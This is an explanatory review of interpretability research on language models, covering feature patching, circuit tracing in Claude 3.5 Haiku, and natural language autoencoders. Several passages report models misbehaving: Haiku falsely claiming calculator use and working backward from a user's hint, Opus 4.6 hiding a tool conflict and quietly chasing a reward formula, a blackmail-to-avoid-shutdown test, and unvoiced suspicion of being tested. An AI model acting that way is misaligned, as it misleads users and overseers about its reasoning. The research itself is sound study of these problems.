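Researchers can also patch a chosen set of features. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (AAAI 2026), Chen, Plaat and van Stein did this with two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. They gave each model the same maths problem in two prompts, one with only the problem and one that began with three examples solved step by step.

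To get features, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and to rebuild the activation from that list. They took the activation at the last token of each prompt in layer 2. Then they copied a set $S$ of feature strengths from the run with worked examples into the run without them:

$$f_{\text{patched}}[i] = \begin{cases} f_{\text{worked examples}}[i] & \text{if } i \text{ is in } S \\ f_{\text{plain}}[i] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

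They rebuilt the activation from the patched list and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. In Pythia-2.8B, the swap consistently made the correct answer more likely. In one setting, swapping just two features raised the log-probability by more than 3.2, which makes the answer about 25 times as likely if the logarithm is natural. In Pythia-70M, the swap had no reliable effect and often made the correct answer less likely.

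The researchers had ranked the features by how much they differed between the two runs. In the larger model, however, features picked at random often helped more than the top-ranked ones. They conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. If so, the ranking didn't find the features that mattered most.

The random features also came from the run with worked examples, so they can't show what kind of information the swap carried. Features from a run on a different problem would be a better control. If those helped as much, the swap probably carried something general, such as the form an answer should take, rather than progress on this problem.

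The swap shows that worked examples change the model's activations in a way that can make the right answer more likely. It can't show whether the steps a model writes produce its answer, because the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The paper nevertheless presents its results as evidence that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful in larger models.

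### When other components compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how far self-repair can hide the effect of removing a component. They had a 7-billion-parameter model complete 1,209 factual statements and removed one layer's contribution at a time by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

Removing an attention layer often caused a later attention layer to contribute more to the original answer. Some late MLPs, which ordinarily lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. These changes were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, a layer that normally adds 2 points to the answer's score would appear to add only 0.6.

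To detect this, researchers can measure two effects. The *total effect* is the change in the answer's score when later components can change in response to the removal. The *direct effect* is the change when all other components keep their values from the ordinary run. In the example, the total effect is −0.6 and the direct effect is −2, so the later components restored 1.4 points. The direct effect alone isn't enough, because it leaves out whatever a component contributes through later ones. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect.

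Individual features can be dispensable too. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Some features responded strongly when a particular name was the answer. Removing one of them reduced the model's preference for the right name by about 0.7 points, but when Munigety removed fifteen of them at once, the model still preferred the right name on 98% of the prompts.

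Layers also counteract one another in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven families of open models, a layer's contribution to the residual stream tends to oppose part of what the previous layer just added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. The stronger a layer's contribution, the stronger the next layer's correction. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why steering often needs extreme strengths, since the next layer may remove part of the added vector.

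### When a patch wakes an idle pathway

Compensation can hide a real cause. A patch can also produce a false one by activating a pathway that the model doesn't ordinarily use, and Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network to show how. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values and then combines them into an output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The output always equals the input, and only $h_3$ passes the input's value to it. $h_1$ changes with the input but has no effect on the output, while $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0.

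We can now patch a run with input 3 using the value from a run with input 5, but only along the direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The two runs differ in $h_1$, so the patch adds 1 to both $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden values change from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 + 3 = 5. This is the output the network would give for an input of 5, even though the patch did not change $h_3$.

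Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. They looked for a direction that the model uses to represent which of the two names came first. To find it, they used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it produces the desired answer. They searched the residual stream and an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute very little to this task. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100%, the preference disappeared on average, and above 100% it reversed.

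| What they patched | In the MLP layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction, without the part that the next matrix ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP layer, patching the trained direction had a large effect, although patching the whole layer slightly helped the model get the right answer. Most of the direction's effect vanished when the researchers removed the part that could not influence the output, which corresponds to $h_1$ in the small network. A direction that carried the real signal should have kept its effect. The residual-stream direction kept its effect, and further experiments supported its role in the model's computation.

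Patching the whole activation is a useful comparison, but it doesn't establish whether a direction is part of the mechanism the model normally uses. Even the residual-stream direction had more effect than the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows how that can happen. If researchers split an activation into perpendicular parts and patch each one separately, the effects add up to that of patching the whole, provided the changes are small. So if patching one direction moves the answer by 3 points and patching the whole activation moves it by 2, patching the rest must move it back by 1. This can happen whether or not the model normally uses that direction to produce the answer.

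The size of the effect also depends on how researchers train the direction. The usual training for DAS keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, a direction trained this way moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. A stronger effect from a trained direction is therefore not better evidence that the model uses that direction.

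### States the model never enters

Idle pathways are one danger of putting a model into a state that ordinary text wouldn't produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found such states after steering with a difference of averages, using DAS, and rebuilding activations with sparse autoencoders. These states are harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but they can also change how the model reaches its answer.

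Grant and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. It adds up the outputs of three units and chooses A if the total is above zero. One of the units computes

$$\max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

and is silent on every ordinary input. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The silent unit now outputs 0.5 and the others output nothing, so the network chooses A entirely because of a unit that no real example of A uses. Adding the same vector to another class B activation, (0, 0, 1, 1), flips the decision through a unit that real examples of A do use. Both flips count equally towards the flip rate.

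High strengths make unnatural states more likely. When $v$ is the difference between two groups' averages, $\alpha = 1$ moves one average onto the other. Esakkiraja and colleagues used strengths from 4 to 12, and up to 30 for GLM on BFCL. If they applied their formula as written, even their weakest steering moved activations four times the distance between the averages. But they attribute the higher values to GLM's larger activations, so they may have rescaled the vector, in which case the true multiples would be different. A researcher can start at the distance between the averages, increase the strength gradually and report the flip rate at each step. Flips that appear only far beyond that distance are weak evidence about ordinary runs.

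The distance between a changed activation and natural ones can be a misleading check on an intervention. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this check by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task where the models chose between "he" and "she", two common measures of distance did worse than chance at identifying the interventions that used a hidden pathway, because these tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than successful interventions that didn't use one.

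Liu and Chen's alternative looks at what happens later in the network. They repeat the intervention but hold each later MLP neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer. If $M$ is the model's preference for that answer and $M_{\text{held}}$ is what remains of it, the score is

$$\frac{\max(0,\ M - M_{\text{held}})}{\text{typical preference in ordinary runs}}$$

If the preference falls from 4 to 1 and is typically 2, the score is 3/2, or 1.5. A score above 1 means that unusual activity added more to the preference than the entire preference in a typical run.

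In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful patching, steering and ordinary DAS interventions scored above 1. The exception was a version of DAS that couldn't use the main directions in which activations vary. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task scored above 1 in some settings, though it rarely succeeded.

The low 0.8% figure is reassuring only about pathways that push single neurons outside their usual range. The score detected 80% to 94% of the successes that used planted pathways of that kind, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The check also does not cover pathways that run through attention.

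### From a flip to the cause of the original answer

An intervention that passes all these checks still shows only that changing the activation can change the answer, not that the activation caused the original answer. For example, Qwen may have declined to play "Baby Shark" because it had no suitable tool. Steering it towards a tool call overrode that decision, but this doesn't show that the model declined because its activation was low along the steering vector.

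Flips away from a tool call are closer to the right test, because they start from runs where the model did call a tool. But subtracting many times the natural difference does more than remove what was there. A better experiment would intervene only at the position just before the reasoning, patching that one direction to its value in a comparable run without a tool call. If the model then didn't call the tool, and the direction passed the checks for idle pathways and unusual activity, that would be good evidence that the original decision depended on that direction. If the model still called the tool, the direction might not matter, or later components might have compensated.

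Even a convincing result of this kind wouldn't show whether the direction worked through the written reasoning. A researcher could test this by giving the steered chain of thought to the same model without steering. If the model still set the volume to 100, the text alone would be enough to produce the effect. If it didn't, the vector must have influenced the decision in some way other than through the text.

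## Tracing the circuit behind a single answer

Steering and patching test a cause that the researcher already suspects. In *circuit tracing*, the researcher picks one token that a model produced and works backwards through the network to find what contributed to it. The result is an attribution graph, which links the prompt to that token through features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

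### Making an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues first train a second network whose units are features that people can usually read. They call it a *cross-layer transcoder*. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it uses features to predict what an MLP will output, so it can take the MLP's place. At layer $\ell$ it computes feature strengths $a^\ell$ from the residual stream $x^\ell$, then predicts the MLP's output $\hat{y}^\ell$ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

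$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell \, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell} \, a^k$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the gap between the predicted and real outputs and penalizes using many features at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at a typical token. Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a *replacement model*.

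To explain one token, the researchers then do the following:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations and attention patterns.
2. Run the replacement model with two corrections. Add an error term wherever a predicted MLP output differs from the real one, and hold attention at the recorded patterns. The output now matches the original model's exactly.
3. Calculate the influence of each source $s$ on each later feature or output $t$ as $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the source's strength and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection between them.
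4. Prune the features and connections that contribute little to the output.
5. Group features that have related meanings and play similar roles.
6. Suppress a group in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

With attention fixed, the influences on a feature simply add up. If a feature receives 3 from one source, 1.5 from another and −0.5 from an error term, its total input is 4. Influence can also pass through several features in a row, so pruning has to count indirect paths. The researchers take the absolute value of every influence and scale the influences so that those entering each feature sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting table, the influence along paths of every length is

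$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

If half of the influence on the output comes from one feature, and 40% of the influence on that feature comes from a second one, this path gives the second feature a score of 0.2. Pruning usually removes about nine in ten features and leaves a set that explains 20% less of the behaviour.

A prompt about Dallas shows how the last step works. Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". There was also a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the features for naming a capital barely changed. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland,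 Haiku answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence of an intermediate step, identifying the state, that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

### A square root, a guess and a hint

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to check three short chains of thought. In one, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph traced its answer to computing the square root of 64, so the written step matched what the researchers could see of the circuit.

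Another problem required cos(23423), which Haiku can't calculate directly. It gave a value and wrote that it had used a calculator, which was false because it had no access to one. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku was probably guessing. The graph is only limited evidence that Haiku didn't work out the cosine some other way, because the transcoder may have missed the calculation. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that Haiku could have favoured certain digits because cosines are most often close to 1 or −1.

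In the third case, the user asked for the same cosine but added that they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Haiku's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5. In the graph, the "4" from the hint and the "5" from the multiplication fed into features for dividing 4 by 5, which promoted a value of 0.8. Haiku then wrote this value as if it had calculated the cosine, and multiplying by 5 gave the user's answer. The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so checking this step to one decimal place would not have revealed a problem.

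Suppressing any of these groups of features weakened the groups after it. Suppressing the "4", "5" or "divide by 5" features moved Haiku's response away from 0.8, and suppressing the later features made Haiku less likely to write the 8.

The researchers then varied the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, Haiku's chain of thought consistently ended at the new suggestion. In the square-root problem, Haiku always computed the square root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct answer, though with some second-guessing.

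This last test needs no access to the network, and it is enough to establish that the hint affected the cosine answer. The graph shows how, by revealing a division that Haiku never wrote down. Barez and colleagues cite the case as evidence of unfaithful reasoning, and I think it is particularly clear because the chain both omits the hint and misstates where a number came from. An editing test might have missed this. If a researcher had changed the 0.8 and Haiku had carried the new number forward, the answer would have seemed to depend on the written step. It probably did, but Haiku had worked backward from the answer to produce that step.

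### Adding 36 and 59

When Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph contained two main routes. One estimated the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "near 92". The other computed only the last digit, combining "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "ends in 5". Together they identify 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the two routes separately. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last digit but left the estimate mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98. It would get 98 if it kept the estimate and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should give 92, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

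The features for adding a 6 and a 9 also turned up in text that wasn't obviously about arithmetic. One example was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku had to predict the year. The volume number plus 1959 gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 + 9" features with "9 + 9" features, the prediction changed to 1998.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. In the graph, the 6 and the 9 do produce the final 5, but no step carries a 1, and the tens digit comes from the estimate of size. They suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. They traced only the answer, so the graph shows that the explanation differs from the circuit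 but not why Haiku wrote about carrying.

### Recognising a name without recalling a fact

Another of Lindsey's circuits helps explain when Haiku gives a plausible answer to a factual question instead of responding that it doesn't know. In conversations with a user, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and pushes Haiku to decline. "Unknown name" features add to this push when a question mentions a person. If Haiku recognises the person, "known answer" and "known entity" features suppress both groups and allow it to respond.

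The model's answer then depends on other features. Features specific to Michael Jordan promote "basketball", but so do features that the word "sport" activates, which promote sports in general. In a smaller 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing either route greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but had less effect on the other route. The first route recalls something about Jordan, whereas the second could supply a plausible sport for anyone. Without the conversation format that triggers the default refusal, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

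The same circuit explains how Haiku responded to questions about two researchers. When asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of Lindsey's co-authors, Haiku replied that it couldn't confidently name one. When asked about Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the features that would have made Haiku decline. Haiku then chose a paper that fitted its information about his field.

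| Question | Usual response | Change to the "known" features | Response after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines to answer | Strengthened | A seemingly random sport, sometimes chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Suppressed | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines to answer | Strengthened | An invented answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | The ImageNet paper | Strongly suppressed | Declines to answer |

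So when Haiku answers, it may only have recognised a name. The circuit is incomplete, though. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. Most of the tests also needed changes much larger than the features' ordinary strengths.

This circuit was also hard to find because an attribution graph normally includes only active features, and the answer about Jordan depends on the "can't answer" features being inactive. The researchers knew to look for them because they had compared questions about known and unknown people.

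### Selected cases

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published cases from these. They treat the cases as proof that a mechanism can occur, not as evidence of how common it is. The square-root and cosine prompts were also artificial, and the researchers had a clear guess about what they would find. An auditor without such a guess would have a harder job. When the researchers traced a model with a hidden goal, they already knew the goal from its training. They warn that their method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

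Other researchers can now apply the method to models whose parameters are public. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have re-implemented it, and that a shared software library supports Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. This makes published circuits easier to check, except those in Haiku, whose parameters Anthropic has not released.

People also make mistakes when they label features. Ameisen and colleagues looked at examples of ordinary text and thought a feature for adding 6 and 9 was for sums that end in 5. They noticed the error only because they could test addition features on every pair of two-digit numbers, and nobody can test a feature related to refusals that exhaustively. *ADAG* (2026) automates some of the labeling by having a language model describe groups of features. That saves time, but the descriptions might be plausible without being accurate, which is the problem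 the graph was supposed to solve.

### When the replacement model computes differently

More fundamentally, the graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same output in a different way from the original. Without error terms, the largest replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest cases. For Haiku, the best transcoder's average reconstruction error was 21.7%. Error terms add back whatever the replacement misses, but nobody can interpret them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the corrected model behaves identically to the original only on the input it was built for.

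Some newer replacement models agree with the original much more often. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports a match on 98.7% of tokens for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The paper used its own prompts, so we can't compare this figure directly with the 50%. Agreement on the output also doesn't show that the two models compute it in the same way.

A better test is to disturb both models in the same way and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues found that the resulting changes were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The graph is therefore a useful guide to which features matter, but it is less reliable for long chains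 of influence.

The suppression tests are not fully independent of the graph. The researchers usually hold attention fixed and often choose the layer where suppression has the largest effect. They also hold activations before that layer at altered values that follow the graph's connections, so some of the predicted changes are bound to appear. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, though these are still subject to the general problems with interventions, such as unnatural activations.

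*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) raises doubts about the features themselves. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting point. If features correspond to something real in the model, they should appear in both transcoders. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 did. That is close to 20,480, the number of features the layer would have if each neuron counted as two, one for positive and one for negative activations. About half of the recurring features closely matched single neurons.

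They also compared how small changes to the layer's input affected the outputs of the real MLP and a transcoder. On a scale where 1 is perfect alignment, the transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron-like features alone also scored about 0.3, while the rest scored only about 0.05. Many features therefore seem to help predict the MLP's output without reflecting how the MLP computes it.

The implications for Haiku's graphs are uncertain. Shabalin and Piotrowski mainly tested transcoders that each replace a single layer, whereas Anthropic's features can write to many layers. The two also found preliminary evidence in two open models that connections across layers are unfaithful to the original computation. But the arithmetic features they examined did correspond to neurons that the model uses. Removing these features' contributions cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. It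 would be useful to know whether features like "known answer" also correspond to neurons that the model uses, but they are much harder to define and test.

### Why the model looked where it did

The original graphs treat attention as fixed, so in the cosine problem they show what Haiku did with the suggested answer but not why it attended to the suggestion. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features related to flattering the user or relying on hints were involved, but their method couldn't test this.

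Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly remove this limit. An attention head, one of several units within an attention layer, decides how much to read from an earlier position by comparing the activations at the two positions. Its score is

$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK} \, x_k$$

where $x_q$ is the activation at the position doing the reading, $x_k$ is the one at the earlier position, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix that belongs to the head. If we write both activations as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, and the largest terms suggest why the head attended there.

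They tested this on a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The old graph traced Haiku's answer, "B", to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show how Haiku chose it. Using the new method, they found heads that attend to options carrying "correct answer" features. Suppressing these features on 1945 and adding them to another option changed which answer Haiku favoured. But the researchers couldn't trace how Haiku had recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms hid most of that step.

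Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. They found that some attention heads responded when the colour and the fruit fitted together, and others when they clashed. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

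The same heads helped Haiku check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again with no clear sign that it had worked out the sum first. A model could therefore judge an equation correctly using a quicker check, but then say it had done the addition. But Kamath's examples don't include the cosine problem, so it is still unclear why Haiku used that hint.

### Circuits in longer reasoning

A graph explains one token, and a chain of thought can contain thousands. Tracing them all would take a lot of compute and produce more graphs than anyone could read. One response is to trace less of the model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds graphs that include only features representing the difference between a reasoning model and its base model. These graphs are simpler, but they leave out the computation the two models share.

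Researchers can also look for patterns across many graphs without reading each one. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) made a graph for each step of Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning and trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from properties such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected. Its AUC was 92% on arithmetic, where the best alternative got 76%, and 70% on GSM8K word problems, where the best alternative got 63%. When they trained it on arithmetic and tested it on the word problems, its AUC fell to 57%, so it hadn't learned a general sign of bad reasoning.

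In one case, the graph helped Zhao and colleagues correct an error. When evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model found that 5 + 9 is 14 but then multiplied by 7 before adding 7. A feature associated with multiplication was unusually active at that point. When they set it to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. This is evidence that the feature contributed to the mistake, at least in the replacement model used for the analysis. But they were testing whether the steps were correct, not whether they were faithful, and they deliberately avoided models that search and backtrack at length.

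Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to detect unfaithful reasoning directly. They selected a few informative tokens in each sentence of the chain and traced a small circuit for them. They then measured how far the pattern of circuits across the chain differed from the pattern in the model's activations for the written sentences. On four sets of questions, this method identified unfaithful chains with 69% to 78% accuracy, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that judged only the text. Zhao's full tracing ran out of memory on two of the four sets.

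The accuracy figures depend on what counted as unfaithful. Shen and colleagues trained their detector on labels from people who judged the chains by set criteria, such as whether the reasoning looked post-hoc. Nobody had independently established what caused the answers. The detector may therefore have learned to predict which chains people find suspicious, and circuits could help it do that even if they don't reveal the real cause. The detector also transferred poorly between maths and the other subjects.

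For long chains of thought from reasoning models, it is still more practical to work with the text. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) leaves out parts of a chain and estimates how much each later part depended on them, but it doesn't identify the features that connect the written steps. It applies this method to four reasoning models on five datasets.

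## Translating activations into sentences

An attribution graph means little until someone has labelled its features, and a long answer would need thousands of graphs. To save that work, researchers train a language model, called a *verbalizer*, to take another model's activations as input and describe them in ordinary words. The two main designs are activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation, and natural language autoencoders, which describe it without being given a question.

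### Activation oracles

Karvonen and his co-workers made each oracle by training a copy of the model they wanted to read, as Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe. A prompt to the oracle contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether a review is positive. After one of the oracle's first layers, the software adds an activation $v$ from the other model to the oracle's own activation $h$ at each placeholder:

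$$h' = h + \|h\| \, \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The fraction rescales $v$ to the length of $h$. If $h$ has length 10 and $v$ has length 50, the software shrinks $v$ to a fifth of its length before adding it, so the oracle receives only the direction of $v$.

The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. In some examples, the oracle had to answer questions about the instructions an assistant had received. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a piece of text. In the rest, it had to predict the words just before or after the activations.

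They then tested the oracles on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The prompts didn't contain the word either, so an oracle couldn't find it by reconstructing the text. On Gemma-2-9B, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracles also did well on two other kinds of secret, though on one of the three kinds a method that used only the model's text worked better.

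### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle's training requires questions with known answers, and nobody has a list of true answers to questions such as why a model refused a request. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this problem by training two copies of a model together. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$, and the *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. The verbalizer's basic reward is minus the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation, $\hat{h}(z)$:

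$$r(h, z) = -\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2$$

For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The reconstructor learns at the same time to rebuild activations from these descriptions. The researchers measure success by the *fraction of variance explained*:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

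Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If the rebuilt activations have an average squared error of 0.2, and guessing $\bar{h}$ every time would give an error of 0.8, the FVE is 0.75. Autoencoders for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

This reward doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled even as the FVE rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed, from the text before each activation, what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer therefore begins by imitating another model's guesses, and the researchers penalised it for drifting too far from this starting point.

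### A planned rhyme and a precalculated sum

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The descriptions of its activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model was planning its rhyme. To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They rebuilt one activation from the original description and another from the edited one, then steered the model with the difference.

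With strong enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled. Replacing the entire activation with the rebuilt one didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in Claude Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The vector might also have made the word "mouse" more likely in general, without changing a plan.

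Another experiment reduces that worry. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by promoting the words it added. However, the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

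The autoencoder also helped explain a misleading report. Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to calculate a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict or revealing where its figure came from. The descriptions suggested that it had already calculated 491 and returned to that answer instead of using the tool's. An attribution graph supported this explanation. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool call, and the model attended more strongly to its own answer than to the tool's.

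### Suspicion that the model did not voice

A model may behave well in a safety test because it suspects it is being tested. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds out something it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him and its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

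Anthropic's announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions showed signs of this kind of suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary use of claude.ai. The rate was 16% in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, although Claude never voiced any suspicion in that test.

These percentages are the share of transcripts in which a grading model found awareness of a test in at least one of 50 descriptions, one for each of 50 random tokens in the transcript. If each description had an independent 0.6% chance of being flagged, about 26% of transcripts would be counted ($1 - 0.994^{50}$). So a figure of 26% doesn't mean that a quarter of the descriptions mentioned a test, or that Claude was 26% sure of being in one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the measure only to compare conditions.

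The comparison with claude.ai used the same rule, so the rule alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But ordinary conversations differ from a coding benchmark in many ways. Anthropic's internal coding sessions are a closer match. The rate there was 4% (2 of 50 sessions), still well below 26%, though 50 sessions are too few to give a precise rate. Both of those sessions were conversations about designing evaluations. The grader also counted descriptions that recognised the benchmark's format, and a model might recognise a familiar format without concluding that it is being tested.

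The measure can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than those in which the model wrote that it was suspicious, probably because it covers only 50 tokens of a long response and can easily miss the relevant passage. Even descriptions of tokens right next to a written suspicion didn't mention it.

Two further experiments changed the measure largely as expected. Rewriting prompts to sound more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, and steering towards or away from awareness of a test raised or lowered it on all six evaluations tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but argue that it might represent an artificial-sounding prompt or a benchmark's formatting rather than a belief. The steering result is more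 specific, because the vector came from comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with a similar one that didn't. Still, adding the idea of a test to the activations should make the descriptions mention tests whether or not the model had suspected one. There is good evidence that the autoencoder picks up something related to tests, but weaker evidence that this is a suspicion, and none of it shows that the suspicion changed what Claude did.

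### Likely text about activations

A verbalizer is a language model that writes likely text, so its description of an activation, like a chain of thought, might be plausible without being faithful. Rewarding it for descriptions that can be used to rebuild the activation doesn't solve this problem, because such a description can still misstate what the activation does.

Šekrst and Geld give the example of a two-part description: the state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first part alone might be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a false account of the state's purpose, would barely change the reward. An intervention could distinguish these versions, because they predict different effects on the model's behaviour.

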